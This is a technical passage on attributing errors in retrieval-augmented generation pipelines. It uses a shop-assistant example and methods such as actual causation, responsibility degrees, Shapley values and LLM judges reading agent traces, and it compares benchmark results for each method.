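The shop can use this to assign blame for an outdated page. If the old sale terms included "valid until 31 March" and the customer bought her item in May, the generator should have rejected them. If they had only a publication date, or no date, a careful reader couldn't have known that they had expired. A ranker that used dates reduced these errors by 4.6 to 10 points, but only when the dates were accurate. However, in *StaleBench* (2026), one generator gave worse answers with a method that nearly doubled how often the search put the current version first.

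### When passages conflict with what the model knows

Ahmed and colleagues found models giving up correct answers when a document contradicted them, whereas the models in *IRB* tended to keep theirs.

Plausibility probably explains some of the difference. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two experiments. In the older one, which swapped one name for another in a passage, models kept their remembered answer 47 percent of the time. In the other, which supplied fluent, consistent text for a false answer, models followed the passage 96 percent of the time. *Task Matters* (2025) also found that models relied more on memory when a passage was less plausible, as in Abbas and colleagues' test with distant years. An outdated official document is highly plausible because its contents were once true.

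The two possible mistakes may not be equally harmful. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) found that errors rose by up to about 70 percent when a model relied on a misleading passage instead of its own knowledge, but by only about 30 percent when it relied on its own knowledge instead of a useful passage. Readers cannot tell from the model's tone which mistake it made. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 expressed more unwarranted confidence as the share of misleading passages grew.

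### Attribution graphs inside the generator

Changing the passages shows which ones affect an answer, but not how the generator used them. To study this, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) built *attribution graphs* in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*. These graphs map how much each word's internal representation contributes to later representations and to the answer.

A language model processes text in layers. In each layer, an *attention* step moves information between words, and a further step transforms the information at each word. Building the graph takes four steps:

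1. Run the model on the question and passages, and record what happens in every layer.
2. Replace the further step in each layer with a *transcoder*, a trained substitute whose output is a sum of a few active units.
3. Hold the attention pattern fixed at its recorded values. The remaining calculation is then linear, so the contribution of each unit to the answer can simply be added up.
4. Add up the contributions for each word, which gives a graph with words as nodes and contributions as weighted links.

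Guo and colleagues had Llama-3 8B answer questions from three benchmarks that require combining facts from several passages. For each benchmark, they compared the graphs of 500 right and 500 wrong answers, graded by another model. The graphs of right answers had longer chains of links, more connections and less concentration on a few words. They also showed more activity in the middle layers, while wrong answers relied more on the early layers. Qwen-3 8B showed similar differences.

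For 667 further questions, the prompt was built to include both supporting and distracting passages. When the model answered correctly, more of the contributions flowed between the words of the question, whereas wrong answers had more flowing from the question straight to parts of the answer that matched the retrieved text. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model fails when it relies on text that superficially matches the question before it has properly processed the question.

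They trained a classifier on the graphs, and it was about 11.5 percent more accurate at spotting wrong answers than the model was when asked to judge its own answers. They also changed the model's attention while it was answering. In the early layers, they multiplied attention among the question's words by 1.5 and halved attention to the passages. In later layers, they strengthened the link between the question and the emerging answer. Accuracy on the 667 questions rose from 56.5 to 61.6 percent, or about 34 more right answers.

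The gain shows that the generator could have done better with the same passages. It is weaker evidence for the explanation, because Guo and colleagues compared the adjusted model only with the original, and some other change to attention might have helped as much. In both of their published examples, the original model stopped before the last step of the reasoning. For example, one question asked which character a singer played in a film, and the model gave the singer's name. Stopping early is a generator error, but not obviously one caused by a distracting passage.

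The comparison of graphs has a similar weakness, because harder questions may produce both shorter chains and more wrong answers without one causing the other. In the three main benchmarks, some wrong answers may also have come from prompts that lacked the necessary evidence, and their graphs would then reflect a failed search. Like the stored prompt, the graph can't show which search stage lost a passage.

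Attention determines which passage the model draws on, and the graph also holds it fixed. The graph can therefore show that the 30 days came from the general returns page, but not why the model attended to that page instead of the sale terms. The results also may not carry over to other prompts. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier findings that individual parts of the attention step can switch between favoring the passages and favoring memory when the conflict between the two changes slightly.

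Ahmed and colleagues used a more tightly controlled design in their work on outdated documents. They paired prompts that differed only in the date of the question and copied the model's internal state at that date from one prompt into the other. In Qwen2.5-72B, this moved the model's preference between the old and new answers by 23.08 logits (the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities). Copying the state at the document's date, which was the same in both prompts, moved it by only 0.04. Because everything else stayed the same, this is good evidence that the question's date changed the answer. But the test covered at most 20 cases per model, all ones where the model already gave the expected answers, and it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial generator rarely have.

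## Dividing blame when several stages are at fault

Reruns sometimes show that no single repair would have corrected an answer. Suppose the shop's retriever missed the sale terms and the generator would have misread them anyway. If the engineer adds the terms to the prompt, the assistant still answers 30 days instead of 14. Giving the original prompt to a generator that never misreads anything doesn't help, because the prompt doesn't include the 14-day limit.

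The assistant answers "14 days" only when she makes both changes at once, so under the but-for test neither stage is to blame, even though the answer was wrong and both products are defective. This customer's case also has no "decisive error", which researchers who study groups of cooperating language models often look for. *DCFA* (2026) defines it as the earliest mistake whose correction could reverse the failure.

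The test has the opposite problem when an error needs two faults, as when the ranker passes on a misleading page and the generator follows it. Each stage then gets full blame. Shah (2026) points out in *Causal Agent Replay* that the two effects add up to about twice the harm.

### Actual cause and degree of responsibility

An *actual cause* is what brought about one particular event, such as this customer's wrong answer, as opposed to what tends to bring about such events. The best-known formal account comes from Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*. It keeps the but-for test but lets the investigator change other facts first. Roughly, a fault caused a wrong answer if three conditions hold:

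1. The fault and the wrong answer both occurred.
2. After some change to other facts, the answer depends on the fault: it is wrong with the fault and right without it.
3. The proposed cause contains nothing superfluous.

As a safeguard, the second condition requires that the answer stay wrong after the change while the fault is in place, even if the steps between the fault and the answer keep their actual values.

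In the shop example, the engineer can suppose that the generator would have read the sale terms correctly. The answer then depends on whether the retriever finds them, so the retriever's miss is a cause. She can also suppose that the retriever found the terms, in which case the answer depends on whether the generator reads them correctly. On this description of the case, both faults are causes.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this into a number:

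degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the fault decisive. A fault that is already decisive has k = 0 and a degree of 1, and anything that isn't a cause has a degree of 0. The main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter has a degree of 1, because one changed vote would reverse the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6.

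In the shop's case, each fault becomes decisive once the other is fixed, so the retriever and the generator each get 1/2. If the ranker would also have dropped the sale terms, each of the three stages would get 1/3.

These degrees needn't add up to one. They add up to 6 for the six winning voters in the 6–5 election, and to 2 for the ranker and generator in the misleading-page case. The degrees describe how close each fault came to deciding the outcome, so they can't be used directly as shares of the blame.

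Chockler and Halpern use "blame" differently, to mean the degree of responsibility someone should have expected to bear, given what they knew or ought to have known beforehand. A shop with good reason to trust its retriever would be less to blame for the miss than one that had seen the retriever fail in tests.

### A misreading that never took place

One could object to assigning the generator half the blame, because it never received the sale terms and so never misread them. The engineer learned only from a rerun that the generator would have misread the terms if it had received them.

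Philosophers illustrate this problem with two children, Suzy and Billy, who each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Billy's aim is just as good, so his rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and Billy 0, but only if the description of the case specifies whose rock hit the bottle. If it specifies only who threw, both children are causes.

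The pipeline has the same structure. If the engineer records only whether each stage was reliable, the retriever and generator get 1/2 each. If she also records whether a misreading took place, the generator gets 0 and the retriever is the only cause. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) builds this second view into a system for investigating accidents among robots and software agents. The system discards every command whose effect never reached the outcome before it grades anything.

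The second description seems to be the better account of what happened to this customer, but the first is more useful for deciding what must change for the next customer to get the right answer.

There is no agreed way to settle such choices. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) revises the account so that the investigator may hold other facts at their actual values but not change them. Under that version, and with the simpler description, the two faults together caused the wrong answer, and each alone is only "part of a cause". Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) develops twelve formal definitions and defends one that differs from Halpern's.

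### How many errors have no single repair

In the invented 1,000-question pipeline, each stage fails on a fifth of the questions. If the failures are independent, at least two stages would have failed in about 94 of the 452 errors, so repairing only one stage would not correct them. The number would be higher if the stages tended to fail on the same questions.

Sharma (2026), in *CausalLoss-Fin*, planted faults in a simulated payment system where programs decide whether to ship an order while messages about the payment arrive late or go missing. Repairing one message at a time identified a true cause in all 295 cases where a single repair could prevent the loss, but in none of the 70 cases where either of two faults alone was enough to cause it.

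Sharma proposes searching for the smallest set of faults that, when repaired together, removes the loss. This search found the cause in every case and took an average of 2.3 reruns. In a broader sample of episodes, the effects of separate repairs did not add up to the total in 27.8 percent, though all of them were zero in only 5.6 percent. These rates come from one simulator. Its programs were deterministic, so a single rerun gave an exact result, but a language model would need several runs of each combination.

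The shop's engineer has at most seven combinations to try: each stage alone, then each pair, then all three. She learns which stages to repair together, but not how to divide the blame between two suppliers.

### Shapley values for the 1,000-question pipeline

Suppose the shop wants to divide all 452 errors among the three stages. The gains from perfecting one stage at a time add up to only 352, so the calculation also needs the gains from perfecting several stages at once.

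| Stages made perfect | Right answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 548 | 0 |
| Retriever | 660 | 112 |
| Ranker | 660 | 112 |
| Generator | 676 | 128 |
| Retriever and ranker | 800 | 252 |
| Retriever and generator | 820 | 272 |
| Ranker and generator | 820 | 272 |
| All three | 1,000 | 452 |

With a perfect retriever and ranker, the gold passage always reaches the generator, which reads it correctly 800 times. With a perfect retriever and generator, the ranker still drops 200 gold passages. The generator answers the other 800 questions correctly and guesses the right answer to 20 of the 200.

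One simple way to divide the 452 errors is to repair the stages in a fixed order and assign each stage the errors that its repair removes. Every order accounts for all the errors, but the shares depend on the order.

| Order of repair | Retriever | Ranker | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, ranker, generator | 112 | 140 | 200 |
| Retriever, generator, ranker | 112 | 180 | 160 |
| Ranker, retriever, generator | 140 | 112 | 200 |
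| Ranker, generator, retriever | 180 | 112 | 160 |
| Generator, retriever, ranker | 144 | 180 | 128 |
| Generator, ranker, retriever | 180 | 144 | 128 |
| Average | 144.7 | 144.7 | 162.7 |

The retriever's share of the blame ranges from 112 to 180, depending on the order in which the stages are improved. A stage gets a larger share when it is improved later, because faults in the other stages no longer cancel out its improvement. Two suppliers could each propose an order that favours them, and the data would not show which order was right.

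The *Shapley value* removes the choice by averaging over every order. For the retriever, the calculation has four parts:

1. It comes first in two orders and adds 112 each time.
2. It comes second, after the ranker, in one order and adds 252 − 112 = 140.
3. It comes second, after the generator, in one order and adds 272 − 128 = 144.
4. It comes last in two orders and adds 452 − 272 = 180 each time.

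The retriever's average is (2 × 112 + 140 + 144 + 2 × 180) / 6 = 868 / 6, or 144.7. The ranker's figures are the same. The generator adds 128 when it comes first, 160 when it comes second and 200 when it comes last, each in two orders, so its average is 976 / 6, or 162.7. Before rounding, the three averages add up to 452.

For any number of stages n, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

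Here S is a set of stages that doesn't include stage i, |S| is its size and v(S) is the gain from perfecting those stages. The sum runs over all such sets, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the stages in S come before i.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Retriever | Ranker | Generator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest fault | 180 | 144 | 128 | 452 |
| Gain from repairing it alone (but-for) | 112 | 112 | 128 | 352 |
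| Gain from repairing it last | 180 | 180 | 200 | 560 |
| Degrees of responsibility, added up | 146.4 | 146.4 | 159.2 | 452 |
| Shapley value | 144.7 | 144.7 | 162.7 | 452 |

The retriever has the largest share of the blame under the earliest-fault rule, and the generator has the largest under every other rule. The earliest-fault counts match those from repairing the generator first, then the ranker, then the retriever. Of the six possible repair orders, this one attributes the most errors to the retriever. Repairing the generator removes the 128 errors made with the gold passage in the prompt, repairing the ranker removes the 144 where it lost the passage, and repairing the retriever removes the remaining 180.

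The fourth row divides the blame for each error equally among the stages that would have failed on that question, so each of them gets 1, 1/2 or 1/3. This method counts hypothetical misreadings as faults. If only faults that took place count, each error has one cause, and the totals go back to 180, 144 and 128.

The Shapley values differ slightly from the fourth row because of lucky guesses. A better search occasionally turns a lucky right answer into a wrong one by giving the generator a passage that it misreads. This lowers the value of repairing the search and raises the value of repairing the generator.

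*Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (Moehle, Boyd and Ang, 2021) compares similar rules for dividing an investment fund's results among the features of its strategy. When two features duplicate each other, the gains from adding each one alone sum to more than the gain from adding both. Repairs to a pipeline's stages depend on each other, so their separate gains sum to less than the gain from making all the repairs together.

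### Choosing what counts as perfect

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that no other division satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the total.
- **Symmetry:** two stages that add the same amount to every combination get the same share.
- **Null contributor:** a stage that never adds anything gets nothing.
- **Additivity:** the shares for two sets of questions add up to the shares for both sets together.

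These are sensible conditions for dividing blame, but applying them requires first deciding what a perfect stage would do. The generator's Shapley value of 162.7 is based on the assumption that a perfect generator always reads the gold passage correctly when it receives it and otherwise guesses as before. If a perfect generator always gave the right answer, even without the passage, repairing the generator alone would correct all 452 errors. Its Shapley value would then rise to 330.7, and the retriever and ranker would get 60.7 each.

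The standard could also be the best product on the market. If the shop already has the best generator, the generator's share of the blame falls to zero. If the retriever and ranker are still compared with perfect ones, each would be blamed for 126 of the 252 errors that remain correctable.

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) face the same choice in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, where they divide credit among the actions of a program that learns by trial and error. They can compare each action with a random one, with the one a fixed reference program would take, or with what the same program usually does.

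In some fields, actual outcomes provide the standard for judging each component. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (Mei and Lin, 2026) divides a bank's error in forecasting loan losses among three models, which predict early repayment, default, and how much of a defaulted loan the bank will lose. Once the forecast period is over, the bank can replace a model's prediction with what happened, so it doesn't have to guess what a perfect model would have predicted.

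Their simplest example forecasts sales as price times volume. The model predicted a price of $2 and a volume of 16 units, for sales of $32, but the true figures were $1 and 10 units, for sales of $10. Correcting the price first assigns $16 of the $22 gap to price and $6 to volume. Correcting the volume first assigns $10 to price and $12 to volume. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, $13 for price and $9 for volume.

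With three models, the bank needs eight totals. Mei and Lin report that each takes at most two seconds to calculate for 40,000 loans over 24 periods. Even here, part of the standard is missing, because nobody observes how much the bank would have lost on a loan that was repaid. Mei and Lin use the loss model's own prediction instead, so that model gets no blame for those loans. The shop's engineer also lacks part of the standard when the generator never received the gold passage, but she can get it by running the generator again.

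### Equal treatment of early and late stages

The retriever and the ranker have the same failure rate, so they get the same Shapley value despite their different earliest-fault counts. Someone looking for root causes might want to assign more blame to early stages. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) describes a way to do this by dropping the symmetry axiom and averaging over only some orders, such as those that place causes before their effects. In a straight pipeline, this leaves one order: retriever, ranker, generator. The shares are 112, 140 and 200, so the retriever gets the smallest share even though the method is meant to favour root causes.

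Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, explain how this happens. If two factors carry the same information, the one that comes first gets the credit, but if they matter only in combination, the one that comes last gets it. In one of their examples, the outcome is the product of two equally important, independent factors that each average zero, and the second gets all the credit. A pipeline's accuracy also contains a product, the chance that the passage arrives times the chance that the generator reads it correctly.

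### Objections a supplier could raise

The retriever's supplier could object that its share of 144.7 is larger than the 112 errors a perfect retriever would have corrected. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, call a division "rational" if it never assigns a group more blame than that group could have removed by itself. The Shapley value can break this rule, as it does here. The largest rational division of the pipeline's errors is 112, 112 and 128, which leaves 100 errors unassigned.

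They also show that the Shapley value can blame someone more for performing better. Suppose a system has only a retriever and a generator and answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly. A perfect generator would raise this to 700, a perfect retriever to 800, and both to 1,000. Perfecting the retriever adds 300 correct answers whether or not the generator is already perfect, so the retriever's Shapley value is 300.

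The supplier then releases a version that returns shorter passages. These are easier for the current generator to use, and it gets 520 questions right, but they leave out details that a perfect generator could have used, so a perfect generator would now get only 600 right. The retriever's Shapley value is now the average of 280 and 400, or 340. The supplier gets more blame even though its update gave customers more right answers, so a contract that set penalties by Shapley value would discourage that update.

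Triantafyllou and colleagues also examine the Banzhaf index, which averages a stage's gains over every combination of the other stages, weighting each combination equally. In the invented pipeline it gives 144, 144 and 162, which add up to two fewer than the total number of errors. In other cases it can assign more total blame than there is harm.

These figures exclude the cost of a repair. Perfecting the generator alone would gain the shop 128, which is less than the generator's figure of 162.7.

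### Uses with language-model agents

Several recent studies apply these methods to agentic systems. Shah estimates how much each step in a run contributed to a bad outcome by having the model redo some steps while holding others fixed. In a simulated test, a failure required two particular steps to go wrong. The method gave those steps scores of 0.44 and 0.45, which sum to 0.89, close to the true total of 0.91. It gave a harmless third step about zero. This shows the calculation works when the causes are known, but the test didn't use a real language model.

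Other studies divide an agent's success among its components. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, ran a small Llama model with all 32 combinations of five additions: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On questions that require several facts, scored from 0 to 1, tool use had a Shapley value of +0.177 and planning −0.029, so planning lowered the score on average. Reflection had a value near zero on these questions but +0.065 on mathematics problems. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, the combinations Liu tested scored almost the same, so there was little difference in success to divide among the components.

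Like ablation, this measures contribution rather than fault. Removing stages can also leave a system that can't run, such as a ranker with nothing to rank. *HiveMind* (2025) skips such combinations, which also makes the calculation faster. Perfecting stages instead of removing them avoids the problem because every combination still runs.

A method described as Shapley-based may still not handle joint faults. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes a Shapley-based way to train groups of agents, but it calculates each worker agent's credit with a but-for test, removing that agent alone and checking whether the answer changes. If two agents find the same fact and either would have been enough, both get zero credit.

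In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose using Shapley values only for successful runs. For failed runs, they propose finding the first error and rewarding later agents that tried to repair it. They haven't tested the proposal.

Du and Chen compared several methods of dividing blame on mathematics problems that a group of language-model agents had answered wrongly. A planner divided up the work, three solvers produced answers, an aggregator combined them and a verifier checked the result. Shapley values had an average error of 0.223 from the correct degrees of responsibility, compared with 0.408 for testing one step at a time. Du and Chen's own method had a lower error, 0.159, but it uses the same account of responsibility that they used to define the correct degrees.

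In Du and Chen's tests, 138 of 145 failures counted as joint faults of a solver and the aggregator, because the aggregator could have prevented the error by carrying out one of its duties. Du and Chen had expected joint faults to be rare, since most of these runs contained one planted fault. When they changed only the list of duties and kept the causal facts the same, the verdict on which components were culpable changed in 69.8 percent of cases.

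The shop faces the same issue when the retriever misses the sale terms and the generator repeats the 30 days from the general page. Both stages failed if the generator's instructions require it to decline when no passage covers sale items, but only the retriever failed if they require it to answer from the closest passage.

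## Asking people or language models to read the trace

Reruns require a system that still behaves as it did when the customer asked, and most of the calculations above also require gold passages. When an engineer has neither, she can give the trace to a colleague or an LLM judge and ask which stage was at fault. Most research on how well this works concerns teams of language-model agents, in which one agent might plan, another browse the web and a third write code. Their traces are much longer than the shop's, but the reader still has to identify which part of the system was at fault.

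### What the reader has to name

A reader usually gets the user's question, the numbered steps of the run and, in testing, the correct answer. She names the component at fault, the step where it went wrong and the reason. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, compared three ways of asking a language model to do this:

- The model reads the whole trace at once and names the agent and the step.
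- The model reads the trace step by step and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- The model decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, reads only that half, and keeps narrowing the search until one step is left.

The order in which a judge reads the trace can affect the verdict. In the case where the shop's ranker cut the sale terms, a judge reading step by step might blame the retriever for placing them 40th and stop before seeing that the ranker failed to move them up.

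Zhang and colleagues tested these prompts on Who&When, their collection of 184 failed runs from 127 systems. A program built 126 of the systems, each to answer a single question, and their runs average about nine steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and average about 52 steps. Three experts marked the decisive error in each run, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

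The table gives GPT-4o's results, averaged equally over the two kinds of system and over tests with and without the correct answer.

| How GPT-4o read the trace | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Narrowing search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading the whole trace at once helped the model identify the responsible agent, but the model did worse than chance at identifying the decisive step. Combining two of the prompts, so that the model first named an agent from the whole trace and then went through that agent's actions step by step, helped a little. On the Magentic-One runs, the combination found 12.3 percent of the decisive steps, compared with 7.9 percent for step-by-step reading alone, but it processed almost nine times as much text as a single reading of the whole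 trace.

Zhang and colleagues consider the verdicts more useful taken together than individually. With all three prompts, GPT-4o blamed Magentic-One's web-browsing agent most often, as the experts did. But this is a fairly easy test, since a judge that always blamed that agent would also pass.

### Better prompts and newer models

One way to improve on a single reading is to have other models check the verdict. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *RAFFLES*, start from the problem of telling a retrieval failure from a generation failure, although they tested their method on Who&When and on mathematical reasoning. It works in a loop:

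1. A judge reads the whole trace and proposes one step. It gives separate reasons for thinking that the step is wrong, that no earlier mistake was decisive, and that correcting this one would have saved the run.
2. Three evaluators, also language models, each check one of these claims and give a confidence from 0 to 100. A simple program checks that the proposed step matches the log.
3. If the four scores add up to more than 350, the verdict stands. Otherwise the judge reads the evaluators' comments and tries again, up to a set number of rounds.

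With Claude Sonnet 4, the method found 51.6 percent of the decisive steps in the short runs and up to 27.6 percent in the Magentic-One runs. A nine-step run cost about 12 cents and took 16 seconds. In roughly a fifth of runs, the verdict was wrong in every round, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to overconfident evaluators. The evaluators apply a but-for test by judging whether a correction would have saved the run, but they only predict the result, which a rerun would measure.

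*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) compared RAFFLES and other earlier methods on current models, giving each the correct answer. Its own method works backwards from the final result, linking each step to earlier steps that assigned the work or share a distinctive number, identifier or quotation. The model then reads the linked steps in detail and the rest as a short outline. The table shows results with Claude Sonnet 5.5. "Guided reasoning" is a single prompt that leads the model through causes and consequences.

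| Method | Right agent | Right step | Right step, Magentic-One only | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 65.8% | 28.3% | 3.4% | 12,400 |
| Guided reasoning | 66.3% | 43.5% | 29.3% | 13,300 |
| RAFFLES | 64.1% | 44.0% | 36.2% | 53,500 |
| CoLFA | 69.6% | 46.2% | 32.8% | 10,700 |

CoLFA's best overall accuracy at identifying the step was 46.7 percent, with a different model. That is much higher than 14.2 percent, but still wrong more than half the time.

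Switching to a newer model did not by itself improve results on the long runs, where the plain prompt still found only two of 58 decisive steps. A better prompt raised this to 17. RAFFLES found 21 at four times the cost, but a difference of four steps is too small to show that its checks are worth the extra expense. On another benchmark, whose traces average 156 steps, the best method that Luo and colleagues tested identified the exact step only 23.6 percent of the time.

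Accuracy at naming the agent varied much less between prompts. This matters for the shop, because naming one of three stages is more like naming an agent than finding one step among 50.

### What full traces change

Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but often not the input it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that a developer could not reliably assign blame from such logs in at least 21 percent of the failures. They collected 220 failed traces from three systems, including the full input to every step and each agent's setup. They then hid parts of the traces from a model that could look up individual steps as it worked.

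| What the model could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Everything except the inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

In the shop's pipeline, each stage's input is mostly the previous stage's output, so outputs alone would reveal more than they do here. They still wouldn't show the generator's exact prompt, which includes its instructions and may lack passages that the packing code dropped.

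Letting the model rerun the system from a suspected step raised its accuracy at finding the faulty step from 30.3 to 33.3 percent. On these traces, the model found 28.1 percent of the faulty steps when it read the whole trace at once and 16.7 percent when it read step by step, the reverse of the result on Who&When. Chen and colleagues suggest that their longer traces overloaded the model when it read them step by step. No single prompt is best for every system, so an operator would have to compare prompts on her own traces.

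The two benchmarks also have different rules for blame. Suppose the shop adds a checker that should catch unsupported answers and order a new search. The retriever misses the sale terms, and the checker approves the wrong answer. Under Who&When's rule, the retriever made the decisive error. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because the run could still have succeeded until the checker approved the answer.

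Zhang and colleagues' formal definition also assumes that every later step goes right once the reader has corrected the mistake, so the retriever would be blamed even if the generator would have misread the sale terms anyway. The two benchmarks' accuracy figures measure agreement with different rules for assigning blame, so an engineer should decide which rule to use before choosing a person or model to read the trace.

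### How far experts agree

The scores above are calculated as if the experts' labels were correct, but the three experts who labelled Who&When were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their own labels, after spending 84 hours on the work. They discussed these labels until they agreed, so the final labels don't show which ones they had doubted.

Chen and colleagues measured agreement before any discussion, using *Krippendorff's alpha*. It compares how often readers disagree with how often they would if they gave out the same labels at random:

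α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The experts reached 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. By Krippendorff's rule of thumb, labels are reliable from 0.80 and good enough for tentative conclusions from about 0.67, so the step labels fall just below the lower threshold.

Suppose two readers sort the 452 errors of the invented pipeline, and each blames the retriever for 40 percent, the ranker for 32 percent and the generator for 28 percent. By chance alone, they would disagree on 66 percent of the errors. With an alpha of 0.72, they would disagree on 28 percent as many, or about 83 errors. With an alpha of 0.64, they would disagree on about 107.

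*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents MP-Bench, a benchmark that keeps disagreements between experts instead of resolving them. Three experts independently read 289 logs from 121 system setups and marked every step they thought had led to the failure, with a reason and a description of what the agent should have done. Of the marked steps, only 16.2 percent were marked by all three experts, 27.8 percent by two, and 56.1 percent by just one. Pairs of experts disagreed in up to about 60 percent of cases.

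The experts disagreed partly because they had different ideas of how to do the task. In one example, one expert expected the team to search the web first, while another thought it reasonable to start by writing code. The experts may also have differed in strictness. An expert who marks every small slip will often disagree with one who marks only serious mistakes, even if both would name the same worst mistake. That may be why agreement looks so much lower here than in Chen and colleagues' data, where each expert chose one step.

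### Is there one right answer?

In and colleagues argue that language models scored low in earlier work largely because the benchmarks allowed only one right answer. They ran each model three times, ranked the steps by how often it blamed them, and compared the ranking with the experts'. They scored the match with NDCG, which Kim and Lee used for passages. Here, NDCG is higher when the steps that most experts marked come first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the long runs and 0.79 on the short ones, while random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31.

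A judge shouldn't lose all credit for choosing a step that one expert in three would also choose. But strict scoring doesn't fully explain the low scores on Who&When. Luo and colleagues kept its single answers, and a better prompt still raised Claude Sonnet 5.5 from two correct steps to 17 on the long runs, which shows that the earlier prompts were poor. MP-Bench also used newer models than the original Who&When tests, so we can't tell how much of the gain in its scores comes from the scoring method.

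The opposing view is that a diagnosis that gets credit for any plausible answer is little help in choosing a repair. With three stages, a judge that blames all of them will always include the faulty one. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found this problem in Aegis, a benchmark where the judge has to name the set of faulty agents. With partial credit, blaming every agent scored 49.2 percent and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0 percent. When only the exact set counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5 percent and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7 percent.

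MP-Bench's ranking is harder to exploit because the order matters, but a judge can still add wrong steps at the bottom of its list without lowering its score.

For repair, the second view seems stronger. The experts' different marks are mostly different guesses about which correction would have helped, and the shop's engineer can test those guesses by substitution. A ranked list is a good way to choose which test to run first. Before she pays to replace a stage, she needs a single answer or evidence that two stages failed together.

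Rerunning the system cannot settle disagreements about what a component was supposed to do. These disagreements arise less often in a fixed pipeline than in a team of agents, because the pipeline's steps are set in advance and nobody can argue, for example, that it should have written code before searching.

### From teams of agents to three stages

The most direct evidence on pipelines comes from Naveed and colleagues, who had two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Haiku 5.5 and Codex with GPT-5.5, read the raw logs of the 1,500 untampered runs described earlier. Both were given written definitions of a fault for each stage, but no correct answers. When Claude Code flagged a stage, it was right 80 percent of the time, but it found only 46 percent of the faulty stages. For Codex, the figures were 76 and 40 percent.

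Naveed and colleagues' own tool, RAGLog, breaks the reading into narrow checks. One check lists the pieces of information the question requires. For each piece, a small language model decides whether it is in the passages the generator received, only in those the ranker dropped, or in none of them. The model then decides whether the answer uses that piece correctly. This resembles following the gold passage through the log, but it doesn't require a gold label. Trained classifiers combine this and other checks into a verdict for each stage.

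| Stage | Faults found by Claude Code | Faults found by Codex | Faults found by RAGLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 65% | 69% | 87% |
| Ranker | 50% | 42% | 77% |
| Generator | 36% | 25% | 75% |

RAGLog used the same model as Claude Code, so the narrow questions and the training probably account for most of its lead. It raised more false alarms, and 68 percent of its flags were correct. Checking each run cost half a cent.

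Both coding agents missed generator faults most often, presumably because finding one means comparing every claim in the answer with the passages. Their counts would therefore understate the generator's share of the blame. If Claude Code read the 452 errors of the invented pipeline and found faults at the rates in the table, it would find 117 retriever faults, 72 ranker faults and 46 generator faults. Ignoring false alarms, the generator's share would fall from 28 to 20 percent.

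On a scale that combines missed faults and false alarms, Claude Code scored 0.74 on DragonBall's generated questions but only 0.35 on real questions from a search engine. Both agents also did much better on faults planted by the researchers than on natural ones, so a test with planted faults may overstate how well a judge performs.

These figures depend on labels from other language models. Two judge models that could see the correct answers agreed on 1,133 of the 1,500 runs, and a third model decided the other 367. RAGLog's classifiers learned from labels produced in the same way, so part of its lead may come from learning the judges' labeling patterns. RAGEC was checked against human labels and matched them on little more than half of the errors. An LLM judge is therefore useful for sorting hundreds of traces and finding the ones worth a closer look, but it isn't reliable enough to settle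 a dispute with a supplier.

### Using several readers

Some precautions make these verdicts more useful:

1. Check the test before blaming a stage. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends first ruling out faults in the evaluation and its environment, such as a broken dependency or a badly written task. In the shop, that includes an outdated reference answer.
2. Write down each stage's job before anyone reads a trace.
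3. Have at least two readers work separately. If they are language models, choose them from different companies. On MP-Bench's long runs, one reading each by three different models scored up to 0.50, compared with 0.44 for three readings by the best single model.
4. Ask about each stage separately, as RAGLog does.
5. Record the reason for each verdict, the passage or sentence it rests on, and what the stage should have done instead. The engineer can then use that better output in a substitution.
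6. Keep every reader's verdict, including those that lost the vote, and store a model's proposal separately from the decision that a person signs.

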